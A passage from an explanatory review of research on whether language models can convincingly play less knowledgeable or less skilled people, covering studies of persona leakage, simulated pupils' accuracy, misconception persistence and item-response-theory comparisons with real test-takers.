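| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 |
| Smaller open-weight models, average | 82 | 87 |

All six proprietary models used the fact at least 99% of the time when the character was allowed to know it, so they weren't refusing to answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked the most of the six, but raising its reasoning effort from low to high cut its net use for foreign speech from 26.0 to 3.0 points. Turning reasoning on made little difference for most of the open-weight models.

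Size alone does not explain these results. In the Qwen3.5 family, net use of foreign speech rose from 13.9 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 82.7 in the 9-billion-parameter one. The smallest models may leak less because they understand the speech less well, not because they keep to the role better. In the Gemma 4 family, net use rose from 12.8 points in the smallest model to 69.7 in the 12-billion-parameter model, then fell to 45.7 in the 31-billion-parameter one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger than any of these, yet its net use was 71.2 points.

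Clearer prompts helped, but not reliably. Adding a sentence saying that the character doesn't speak the language lowered average net use by 32.7 points, though six of the 11 models still scored between 39 and 69. Asking the model to first list what the character could perceive cut net use by about 65%, but this failed when the model included the forbidden fact in the list.

Small formatting changes could also make a model use information it had previously ignored. On one set of prompts, Gemma-4-31B never used speech its character couldn't hear, but changing only the layout of the scene record raised its net use to 62 points. A combination of four changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. An experimenter whose model ignores a fact under one prompt therefore has to test it again whenever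 she changes the prompt. Average net use fell to zero only when Zhang kept the forbidden content out of the prompt, either by deleting the event or by replacing it with what the character could observe.

The proprietary models' scores are the best evidence that a capable model can follow an instruction to ignore something, but their task was easier than a simulated reader's. A character could pass by saying it hadn't caught what was said, while a reader in the hundred-question experiment has to pick an answer. Zhang did not run the search test on the proprietary models, so we don't know whether the hidden fact would have influenced their choices.

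The forbidden fact in these scenes was also in the prompt, and the scene record marked it as something the character could not perceive. A fact stored in the weights has no such mark, so the model has to judge whether the character would know it. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) study stored facts in *CHARM*, testing separately whether a model recognises the limits of a character's knowledge and whether it respects them. According to Zhang, their models also recognised these limits and then answered beyond them. Li and colleagues tested stored facts too, but on models that are now about a year old or older. The newest models may do better with stored facts, but success with a fact in the prompt is not enough to show that.

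### How people pretend not to know

People also have trouble ignoring what they know. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who learn how something turned out misjudge what they would have believed without that knowledge, and that telling them to correct for this does not remove the bias. But people are surprisingly good at acting ignorant, which is a different task from judging what they would have believed.

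In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) asked 1,001 adults to play either Battleship or Hangman online. Each person played five normal games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen. When the solution was visible, players had to play as if they couldn't see it, and they were told they would earn a bonus if these games resembled real ones.

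Players pretending not to know the answer played games of about the right length. In Battleship they took 15.8 guesses on average, compared with 16.1 in normal games. In Hangman they made 2.8 wrong guesses, compared with 1.9 in normal games, but they made more mistakes on the words that normal players found harder, with a correlation of 0.97. Their wrong guesses made sense given what they were pretending to know. They also reproduced some of the timing of normal play, such as slowing down after a successful guess. Only 20 of the 500 Battleship players gave themselves away completely by finding every ship without a miss.

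Their mistakes were mostly those of someone acting out a typical game. In Battleship they exaggerated the difference in timing, making successful guesses 293 milliseconds faster than misses, compared with 109 milliseconds in real play. The number of misses also varied much less from game to game than in real play. In Hangman they relied too heavily on common letters such as E and T and paid less attention to the clues. A simulated crowd that pretended in the same way could have a realistic average score but too little variation.

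In one test, knowing the answer interfered with the pretence. Players continued a half-finished game of Hangman in which the hidden word was a fruit and the visible letters were _A_A_A. Among players who didn't know the word, 90% guessed B or N, presumably thinking of BANANA. Among those who knew the word but pretended not to, 78% guessed B or N when it was BANANA, but only 29% did when it was PAPAYA. Many of the players who knew it was PAPAYA avoided P, which would have looked suspicious, but failed to realise that an ignorant player would have thought of BANANA first.

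A simulated reader faces the same difficulty. To act ignorant convincingly, it has to avoid the right answer and also work out which wrong answer would tempt someone who didn't know.

Other players who watched recordings of the games and tried to spot the pretenders were right 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. A simple statistical classifier was right 72% of the time for Battleship and 60% for Hangman, based on how fast people played, how sensible their guesses were and how many guesses were irrational. As with the clean reasoning in the forecasting study, statistics revealed signs of hidden knowledge that people missed in individual cases.

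These results don't show that people feign ignorance better than models, since the two groups did different tasks. People were also imitating themselves and had just played a practice game without the solution, whereas a model playing a retired bus driver has to imitate someone else. Still, people's errors came mostly from an oversimplified idea of how they would play, while the forecasting models' errors came from using the answer.

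### What the instruction leaves in the model

A persona prompt changes a model's input but not its weights, so any fact stored in the weights remains there. The prompt might nevertheless change how the model processes that fact while playing the role, which researchers can examine by looking at the model's internal activity.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied models playing 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. They trained truth probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to tell true statements from false ones. They applied the probes to claims that the persona would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether.

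Sturgeon and colleagues report that persona prompts made Llama 3.3 70B answer questions about its identity in character every time but changed its internal representation of truth very little. Further training on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

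The role did have some effect inside the model. The probes consistently rated falsehoods the persona would have believed as more true than other falsehoods on the same topics. However, the probes may detect how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true, and the experiment concerned false beliefs, which may work differently from ignorance.

The researchers also tested whether models would defend the false beliefs when challenged. They had a model state one of the persona's beliefs, then asked whether it was sure and said that many experts disagreed. The model they had trained on in-character answers defended the belief only 14.2% of the time.

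Advice in the hundred-question experiment applies the same kind of pressure. A capable model might at first answer as if it lacked a fact, then use that fact as soon as an adviser gives it a reason to reconsider. It would accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones, and the experimenter would credit the advice for answers the model already had.

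## Can a capable model play a less able person?

A ten-year-old can have every fact she needs on the page and still answer a question wrongly because she misreads a sentence or fails to connect two paragraphs. To play her, a model has to hold back skill as well as facts, and a limit on skill is harder to put into an instruction. Given "You read like a ten-year-old", the model has to work out which questions a ten-year-old would miss, whereas "You have never studied chemistry" at least specifies what to leave out.

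### A reading test for ten-year-olds

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils chose from 156 short texts and answered questions about them, giving almost 72,000 responses that a program could mark. Balog and Bakken split the classes in half. The 1,198 pupils in the half they used for comparison averaged 68.7%, and the rest averaged 66.1%.

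They then replaced each of the 1,198 pupils with a simulated one that answered the same questions. They prompted the model to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old in Norway would, and added that the pupil might not always answer correctly. The six models' average scores ranged from 95.6% to 98.5%. Translating the prompt into Norwegian lowered the scores of two models by only 0.3 points each. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini, and Gemini 3.7 Flash slightly higher than the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the more capable model in each pair was slightly further from the pupils' scores.

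The models scored 27 to 30 points higher than the pupils, and Balog and Bakken's own checks suggest that this was mostly because the models read better, not because of the "global knowledge" they blame. Balog and Bakken made sure that every question could be answered from its text alone, and removed two texts that depended on pictures, so the pupils and the models all had the answers in front of them. Telling the models to forget facts would therefore have done little to lower their scores. Some of the pupils' errors may also reflect tiredness, boredom or anxiety rather than ability.

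Telling a model to act as a weaker student has little effect on its accuracy on other tests. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), a weak-student persona never lowered the accuracy of any of five GPT models by more than three points on exams such as the SAT, and sometimes raised it.

Balog and Bakken also told two models that the pupil was a below-average reader who gets about two out of three questions right. The gap between Llama 3.3 70B's score and the pupils' average barely changed, from 27.9 points to 27.7, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's gap shrank from 28.5 points to 7.3. The instruction would be awkward to follow in any case, because each prompt contained a single question. A model could not keep a running score, so it had to predict each time whether the pupil would miss that question.

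### Why guessing looked more like the pupils

A simulated class could have the right average and still be unrealistic if every pupil in it got the same score. Balog and Bakken therefore also compared how the scores were distributed, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To calculate it, sort the scores into bands and find the share of each group that falls in each band. If P is the real pupils' share of a band, Q is the simulated pupils' share and M is the average of the two, then

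JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over all the bands. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. (Balog and Bakken don't state the base of the logarithm, but one of their scores is above the maximum that natural logarithms would allow, so it was presumably 2.)

Here is an invented example with three bands:

| Score | Pupils | Random guessers | Capable model |
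|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 50 to 90% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| Above 90% | 20% | 0% | 90% |

The guessers' scores diverge from the pupils' scores by 0.31, and the model's by 0.42. Neither set is very close, but the guessers' scores overlap more with the pupils'.

The real data followed the same pattern. Random guessing had a divergence of 0.518 from the pupils, while the six models had divergences between 0.634 and 0.773. The two halves of real pupils differed by only 0.006. Guessing came closer than the models because guessers' scores vary more, even though their average of 37.8% was slightly further from the pupils' average than any model's was. Each pupil answered about 30 questions. Over that many questions, luck alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 9 points for guessers and about 3 points for a model that is right 97% of the time. Nearly all the models'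 simulated pupils therefore scored in a narrow band at the top of the scale, where there were few real pupils.

This comparison shows how narrow the models' scores were, but it doesn't make guessers good participants. They don't read the text, so improving it couldn't help them.

Simulated pupils can also have a low divergence and still make the wrong mistakes. Balog and Bakken changed some of two models' correct answers to wrong ones at random until the average matched the pupils'. This cut the divergence to about 0.1. But the questions that were hard for these simulated pupils were almost unrelated to the ones that were hard for real pupils. The rank correlations were below 0.1, compared with 0.845 between the two halves of real pupils. An experimenter who used these simulated pupils would be testing her advice on problems that real people don't have. Balog and Bakken's own remedy, which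 limits how much of the text the model can retain, raised the correlation to about 0.3.

### The competence paradox

Yuan and colleagues attribute the competence paradox to a model's inability to "unknow" a method it has learned, which would explain results like these. The model reasons from the expert's solution even when the prompt describes a novice. Its mistakes are therefore small departures from that solution, whereas a real novice's mistakes often follow from a misconception.

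Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so that 325 − 74 comes out as 351 instead of 251. Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for a model simulating such a pupil. It has to make this error whenever a problem calls for borrowing. Its explanations have to fit the error and stay the same when the teacher rewords the problem or keeps talking. It also has to do everything else as well as a pupil of that level should, so it should get 325 − 14 right. A model that gives random wrong answers could match the pupil's test score, but it would not meet any of these requirements.

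The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, and the central step of its argument is open to question. A prompt leaves a model's skills in its weights, but they won't necessarily appear in its answers. A teacher who can subtract can still demonstrate a pupil's faulty method on the board, because she knows the rule the pupil follows. The paradox is more convincing when the model has no rule to follow and must invent a novice from a label such as "fifth-grader".

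Yuan and colleagues' recommendation fits this reading. They ask researchers to state what a simulated learner knows, where her errors come from and how she changes with teaching. They also grade simulations on a five-level scale. Simulations at the lowest level specify none of this, while those at the highest fit the learner's behaviour to data from real people. The fifth-grader prompt would be at or near the bottom of this scale.

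### Novices who think too clearly

Most of the evidence so far concerns final answers, but experiments with tutors also depend on what a simulated student says while working. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) used recordings of ten university students thinking aloud as they solved chemistry problems with tutoring software. For each of 630 remarks, the researchers prompted GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next one. One version of the prompt included only the student's previous remark, and the other added the problem, what the student had entered and the tutor's feedback.

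The novices GPT-4.1 played were wordy and already knew how to reach the answer. After a student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 reconstructed the whole problem and solved it step by step. After "Let's get the second hint", it explained the full solution, so the student it was playing no longer needed the hint.

Borchers and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's remarks with what the students really said next, using a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. The model's remarks scored only 0.16, or 0.19 with more context. They were also much more similar to the preceding text than the students' own remarks were, by 0.22 with little context and 0.44 with more. Length may explain part of this difference, because a long remark that restates the problem will resemble the text before it. But the examples suggest that real students also jump around and leave things unresolved,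 while the model organizes and resolves what they said.

GPT-4.1 also estimated the chance that the student would get the next step right. The students succeeded about 36% of the time, but its estimates averaged 69% with little context and 83% with more. Asking for a yes-or-no prediction reduced the overestimate to 6 percentage points with little context and 20 with more, but GPT-4.1 remained barely better than chance at predicting which steps the students would get right.

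WizardLM-2-7B, a smaller model with seven billion parameters, produced the same over-coherent remarks and overestimated the students by 38 to 55 points. This is evidence that a small model will not automatically sound like a novice. However, the evidence comes from ten students in one subject, both models are well over a year old, and the researchers deliberately kept their prompts minimal.

### Misconceptions that don't survive a correction

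A simulated student's misconception should last until someone addresses it. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested this on seven open models with about 2,000 maths problems. Each model received a problem and a wrong answer, with instructions to respond as a student who believed that answer. It then received one of three types of teacher feedback. Targeted feedback explained the misconception behind the answer, misaligned feedback explained a different misconception, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong and asked the student to try again.

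The researchers counted how often each comment led to the correct answer. Their selective flip score is the rate after targeted feedback minus the average of the other two rates. A student who changes her mind only when the teacher addresses her actual mistake would score close to 1. The table shows some of the results for arithmetic problems with the basic prompt.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective flip score |
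|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models mostly solved the problem again. In one case, a student had been asked to solve |x + 1| = −14 and had answered 13. The misaligned feedback was about splitting up the expression inside the bars. The model replied that an absolute value can never be negative, which is the right objection, but the teacher had not raised it.

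Participants like these would make it hard to tell good teaching from bad. With GPT-OSS-120B as the student, a careful explanation of the misconception would seem only 3 points better than "try again". The four-billion-parameter Qwen model would be no more useful, because it is already good at arithmetic despite its small size.

One weakness of the experiment is that Do and colleagues never told the models what the misconception was, so the models had to infer it from the wrong answer. Several could. When asked to explain the wrong answer first, the stronger models often gave reasoning that fitted the misconception, then dropped it as soon as the teacher commented. The study also didn't compare the models with real students, some of whom would surely find their own mistake after being told to try again. Even so, a student who finds the mistake 93% of the time can't have much of a misconception.

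Do and colleagues report that more capable models were less selective. Part of this pattern comes from how they measured it. They used a model's success after generic feedback as their measure of capability, and the selective flip score subtracts half of that same number. A model that is right 95% of the time after "try again" also leaves targeted feedback almost no room to do better. The result is still a problem for anyone using these models as students, but it doesn't show that capability makes a model worse at keeping to a role. (Training the models on examples of selective behaviour helped a good deal, with gains of up to 0.56.)

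### A study in which capable models leaked less

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about capable models. They studied conversations between teachers and simulated pupils from a system for practising teaching skills. Each of the three pupils had a detailed profile of what to know and what to get wrong. Cecilia, a first-grader, adds by drawing circles and counting on. Raphael, a third-grader, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Caleb, a fifth-grader, insists on comparing all five properties of a mystery powder to identify it, even when fewer would do.

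Xu and colleagues analysed 3,339 pupil utterances from 130 conversations and found that pupils most often broke their profiles by being too competent, a failure the researchers call "knowledge leakage". For example, Raphael was supposed to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column, which would have given 315 when the teacher asked how many apples were left after taking 30 from 325, but he gave the correct answer, 295. The researchers use "metacognition leakage" for cases where a pupil notices or corrects a misconception he is supposed to keep. Raphael did this when he said he thought he had gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit each time.

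Together these two kinds of leakage made up at most 79% of the violations for Raphael, 66% for Caleb and 44% for Cecilia. Excess competence was the main problem for Raphael and Caleb, but more than half of Cecilia's violations were of other kinds, such as failing at something she should have been able to do. GPT-4o played Cecilia and GPT-5.3-chat played the other two, so the difference could come from the model or the task. The figures also don't measure how common violations are, because Xu and colleagues kept only conversations that contained at least one.

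They then took cases in which Raphael or Caleb had been too competent and put the same teacher question to five model configurations, three times each. Some runs gave the model only the question. Others also included the earlier conversation in its instructions, replayed it turn by turn, or reran it with the model generating its own replies. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, the model that had originally failed, broke the profile again.

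| What the model saw | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Conversation in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Conversation replayed | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation regenerated | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Most of the other configurations also leaked more during a conversation than on a single question. More capable models generally leaked less, the opposite of what we would expect from the competence paradox. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort slightly reduced leakage on single questions but increased it in conversation.

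Both comparisons are hard to interpret because Xu and colleagues used only cases where GPT-5.3-chat had failed, which favours the other models. Suppose two models each leak on 10% of a teacher's questions, but on different ones. If we test both only on the questions where the first model leaked, the second will appear much better, even though they are equally good overall. GPT-5.5's advantage over GPT-5.3-chat is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model.

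Comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini is fairer, since none of them produced the original failures. However, GPT-5.5 was one of the four models that judged whether replies fitted the profile, although the researchers settled disputed cases by hand. The sample is also small, as the percentages are consistent with about 20 cases for Raphael and 17 for Caleb, all played by OpenAI models.

Selection also affects the comparison between conversations and single questions. GPT-5.3-chat had originally failed in the middle of a conversation, so replaying that conversation recreates the circumstances of the failure, while asking the question alone removes them. A fair test would also need questions that the model had failed in isolation. GPT-5.3-chat leaked less when it regenerated the conversation than when it saw the original, as we'd expect if selection explains part of the difference. But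 it still leaked more than when asked the question alone, so conversation probably does make the role harder to keep.

### More skill to hide, and more skill at hiding it

These studies are easier to reconcile if we separate two things that improve with capability. Let s be the chance that a model can do something its role rules out, and r the chance that it keeps to the role when it could do better. The chance of leakage is s(1 − r). A weak model might have s = 0.3 and r = 0.2, which gives 24% leakage. A stronger one with s = 0.9 and r = 0.3 would leak 63% of the time. But s can't rise above 1, so once a model can do everything the role forbids, only r can still improve, and leakage falls. A model with s = 1 and r = 0.9 would leak 10% of the time. In Zhang's scenes with overheard speech, leakage rose and then fell in this way as the Gemma 4 models got larger.

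On primary-school reading and arithmetic, s is already close to 1 for most current models, including some small ones. The studies differ in how much help they gave the models with r. Raphael's profile states the rule he follows, so a model that is good at following instructions has a rule to apply. Do and colleagues told the model that the student believed her answer but not why, and the fifth-grader prompt included little beyond the pupil's age, so even a better model would have had no rule to follow.

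*Toward a Benchmark for Controllable Simulation of Imperfect Students* (2026) describes tests in which models played pupils who had kept some maths skills and forgotten others. The average mismatch with the requested pattern was 0.08 to 0.12 when the prompt combined explicit constraints with worked examples, and 0.46 to 0.59 with either one alone. A model that got half of every skill's questions right would have a mismatch of 0.5. The target is somewhat artificial, because a perfect imitation has to get every question on a forgotten skill wrong, while real pupils sometimes guess correctly.

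More capable models may also be better at working out what a mistaken person would say. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), a model that solved 92.4% of a set of maths problems reproduced students' wrong answers 66.3% of the time, while one that solved 74.1% reproduced them 40.6% of the time. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), models rated the difficulty of questions, and a weak-student persona changed the ratings of GPT models more than those of two small Llama 2 models.

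No study has varied both the model's capability and the role's level of detail, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Llama 3.3 70B failed to follow a plain request for 65 to 70% accuracy, so a clearer instruction isn't always enough.

*HACHIMI-II* works out what the role should say by having a model predict, in the third person, what a particular pupil will do. In one example, a pupil walks 300 metres at 10 metres a minute and back at 15, and has to find the average speed. The correct answer is 12. From the pupil's earlier work, the model predicted that he would average the two speeds and answer 12.5, and he did get the question wrong. The model needs to know the correct method to make that prediction, so its skill is useful and doesn't have to be suppressed.

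The researchers compared this with ordinary role-play, using the same 397-billion-parameter Qwen model for both. Role-played pupils scored about 50% on Chinese primary-school maths, where real pupils scored 83%, and about 82% on a Brazilian science exam, where real students scored 39%. A capable model given a role prompt can therefore score too low as well as too high. The predicted pupils averaged 82.8% and 38.4%, almost the same as the real scores.

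The predictions were less accurate on individual questions. In the maths test, 75% of them matched whether the real pupil got the question right, but predicting that every pupil would get every question right would have matched 83% of the time. The method reproduces each pupil's overall ability much better than which questions the pupil misses.

It also needs records of real pupils, and an experimenter testing a new kind of help has no records of how people respond to it. She could write the response into the profile herself, as the designers of the teaching system did. They wrote in Raphael's profile that he may follow a teacher's directions for a while but never learns to borrow. That suits a teacher who is practising how to draw out a pupil's thinking, but it would fix the result of an experiment that compares tutors, because no tutor could teach Raphael to borrow.

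## Do smaller models answer more like real people?

A small model makes mistakes without being told to, which makes it an appealing substitute for people. As with the ten-year-olds' reading test, it has to match people's average score, the spread of their scores and the particular errors they make. Most studies check only one or two of these.

### How item response theory measures difficulty

To compare models with pupils, researchers often use item response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is from a record of right and wrong answers. The simplest version, the Rasch model, puts ability and difficulty on one scale. If a person has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the chance of a right answer is

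P(right) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

A computer program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded answers most likely. A rough shortcut for a question's difficulty is ln((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of people who answer it correctly, so a question that 80% get right has a difficulty of −1.4 and one that 20% get right has a difficulty of +1.4. Given the difficulties, a person's ability is the value at which the formula predicts the score she got.

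The shortcut fails when everyone answers correctly, because the logarithm then has no finite value. Two questions that a simulated class never misses look equally easy, even if half of real pupils miss one of them. Hyper-accurate participants therefore provide almost no information about which questions are hard.

### Average pupils by accident

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, used the Rasch model to place 11 language models on the same ability scale as American pupils. They took 489 multiple-choice questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests a representative sample of pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12 and publishes the share who chose each option. They converted each language model's ability into a percentile, with the average pupil at 50.

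The table shows four of the models, which were not told to act like pupils. SocraticLM is a seven-billion-parameter maths model trained further on teaching material.

| Model | Maths, grade 4 | Maths, grade 8 | Maths, grade 12 | Reading, grade 4 | Reading, grade 8 | Reading, grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 64 | 53 | 49 | 99.7 | 95 | 81 |
| Mistral 7B | 64 | 44 | 64 | 94 | 85 | 84 |
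| SocraticLM | 99 | 99.7 | 97 | 60 | 34 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 99 | 96 | 99.9 | 97 | 84 |

Llama 2 13B performed like an average pupil in maths, but in reading it beat almost every fourth-grader. SocraticLM showed the opposite pattern. These models matched pupils only in the subject where they were weak, so an experimenter who finds a match in one subject can't assume it will hold in another. Small models aren't always weak, either. Qwen2.5-7B, with seven billion parameters, scored at the 99.6th percentile in fourth-grade maths.

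Srivatsa and colleagues then told the models to answer as an average pupil in the relevant grade. This changed some models' scores a lot, but didn't reliably bring them close to the average. In fourth grade, Qwen2.5-7B fell to the 19th percentile in maths and from the 98th to the 5th in reading, about where random guessing would put it. GPT-3.5 was close to average in fourth-grade maths, at the 45th percentile, but fell to the 12th in eighth-grade maths. The reasoning model o3-mini's scores hardly changed. No combination of model and prompt matched the average pupil across both subjects and all three grades.

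### Which questions do people find hard?

A model with the wrong average score might still do worst on the questions people find hardest. The best-known evidence that weaker models match people better in this way comes from *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated classes of pupils answering 631 NAEP maths questions. Each class had 300 pupils at four skill levels, from 75 "below basic" to 45 "advanced". The prompt gave the pupil's grade, NAEP's description of the skill level and the topic of the question, and told the model to forget completely that it was an AI. The researchers then correlated the share of simulated pupils who got each question right with the share of real pupils who did.

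They also asked the models directly what percentage of pupils would answer each question correctly. The estimates' correlations with the real percentages were all between −0.14 and 0.15. The simulated classes did much better, as the table shows. "Own accuracy" is the share of questions the model got right when it simply tried to solve them.

| Model | Own accuracy | Grade 4 | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
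|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74% | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
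| Qwen3 4B | 93% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker maths simulate pupils better, presumably because a model must itself find a problem hard in order to reproduce a struggling pupil's answers. The Gemma models were weaker at maths than the Qwen models and had higher correlations in most cases.

But the comparison is mostly between families of models. Within the Gemma and Llama families, the larger and more accurate model usually did at least as well as the smaller one. Gemma 3 27B beat Gemma 3 4B in every grade, and Llama 3.3 70B beat Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B solved almost the same share of the questions, but Gemma gave some of the best estimates and Llama some of the worst. Across the ten models, the correlation between a model's accuracy and the average of its three correlations is only about −0.3, which could easily be chance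 with so few models. Something about how Google trained the Gemma models may matter more than their weakness at maths.

The sample answers suggest a possible cause. In one question, pupils had to find the expression that does not equal two times five times eight. Llama 3.1 8B, playing a below-basic pupil, worked out the product as 40 instead of 80 and still chose the right option. Playing a proficient pupil, it wrote that it thought the answer was A and then chose B, which was correct. Gemma 2 9B, playing a below-basic pupil, calculated three times 20 as 50 and went on to choose a wrong option. A few transcripts can't establish the cause, but a model that adds mistakes to its explanation that don't affect its answer will produce a simulated class that scores too high.

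Averaging three Gemma models produced the highest correlations in the paper, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. Acquaye and colleagues chose these three because they had performed best, apparently on the same questions, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new ones. On 150 maths questions from British schools, Gemma 2 9B reached a correlation of only 0.31, slightly higher than those of two models the researchers had trained for the task.

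Other studies find no simple relationship with size. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* asked 21 models to rate the difficulty of questions from four exams. GPT-4.1's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with real difficulty, compared with 0.34 for the newer GPT-5 and 0.04 for Llama 2 7B. The smallest models were among the worst judges, but the most capable model wasn't the best.

The researchers also fitted a Rasch model to the 21 models' own answers, as if the models were a class of students. The resulting question difficulties correlated at 0.39 with human difficulty on the maths part of the SAT, the American college admission test, but at only 0.13 on the medical licensing exam. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the third that people found hardest. Weak models' answers might have been more informative about those questions, but even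 Llama 2 7B got 71% of the whole exam right.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on medical exam questions, without asking them to play a role. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option, which can show uncertainty even when the model answers correctly. On the exam for doctors, the probabilities from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model tracked human difficulty best, with a correlation of 0.33. On the exam for physician assistants, Llama 3.1 70B did best, at 0.39. When the researchers counted only right and wrong answers, the best models had 30 and 8 billion parameters, each with a correlation of 0.27.

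Neither the largest nor the smallest models had a clear advantage here. A capable model can also be more useful as a judge than as a participant. Xiong and colleagues showed Gemma 4 31B pairs of questions and asked which one examinees would find harder, and it reached correlations of 0.42 and 0.44.

Acquaye and colleagues used smaller models so that other people could repeat and afford the work. Xiong and colleagues wanted testing organisations to be able to run their method without sending secret exam questions to an outside company. These reasons have little to do with ignorance. *Teach2Eval* comes closer, because it deliberately chose student models that were bad at solving problems, but it did not compare them with real pupils.

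### Right order, wrong level

A high correlation means that simulated pupils find roughly the same questions harder as real pupils do, but they may still get too many or too few of them wrong. If 90%, 70% and 50% of real pupils answer three questions correctly, and 99%, 98% and 97% of simulated pupils do, the correlation is perfect, but the simulated pupils make almost no mistakes that advice could correct.

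Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5's answers ranked questions by difficulty in nearly the same order as people's answers did, with a rank correlation of 0.87. But the typical error in the difficulty estimates was 1.9 units, on a scale where the real values ran only from −2 to 2. Zhou, Liu and colleagues attribute the error to two separate faults. Simulated examinees are too accurate, which shifts all the estimates, and too alike, which squeezes the estimates together.

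As Zhou and colleagues recount, Luca Benedetto and co-workers described a "curse of hyperaccuracy" in 2024. They measured whether a model's accuracy rose as the prompt described a more able student. On a set of science questions, GPT-4 scored 0.74 on this measure and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 0.86. A likely explanation is that a model that answers almost everything correctly in the weakest role has little room to improve in stronger ones. Both models are now old, and a model could put the roles in the right order and still make every student far too able.

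Zhou and colleagues tried to correct both faults by giving models more detailed roles. They used 15 fraction problems that 536 pupils had answered, and identified five skills the problems required, such as borrowing from a whole number. Each simulated pupil either had or lacked each skill, which gave 32 possible profiles. The prompt stated in plain language what the pupil could and could not do.

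Without profiles, Gemini 3.0 Flash with reasoning turned on had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the real difficulties and a typical error of 6.31 units. Random profiles changed these figures to 0.86 and 1.30. When the profiles appeared in the same proportions as among real pupils, the figures were 0.90 and 0.90. (The researchers estimated those proportions from the same 536 pupils they used for comparison, so the last result is not a test on new people.)

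Of the eight configurations, those with reasoning turned on benefited most from the profiles. A capable model can therefore produce a realistic class when its prompt specifies which skills each pupil lacks. This is much harder for the hundred questions, because knowing an isolated fact doesn't depend on a short list of skills. The experimenter would have to list the facts each reader lacked, while a small model already lacks some of them.

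### Do small models choose the same wrong answers?

Pupils who miss the same question can choose different wrong answers. Acquaye and colleagues checked how often the most common wrong answer in their simulated classes was also the most common wrong answer among real pupils. The two matched about 31 to 47% of the time across the ten models.

The researchers call this modestly above chance, which they put at 25% for questions with four options. But a four-option question has only three wrong answers, so choosing one at random would match about 33% of the time, or 25% with five options. Some models may therefore have done no better than chance. Researchers could use the simulated classes to estimate how many pupils would miss a question, but not which wrong answers those pupils would choose.

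If real people choose B because of a common misconception and the small model chooses C, explaining why B is wrong will help the people but not the model. If a question has only two options, people and the model can only make the same wrong choice, but their reasons for it can still differ.

### Eleven copies are not a crowd

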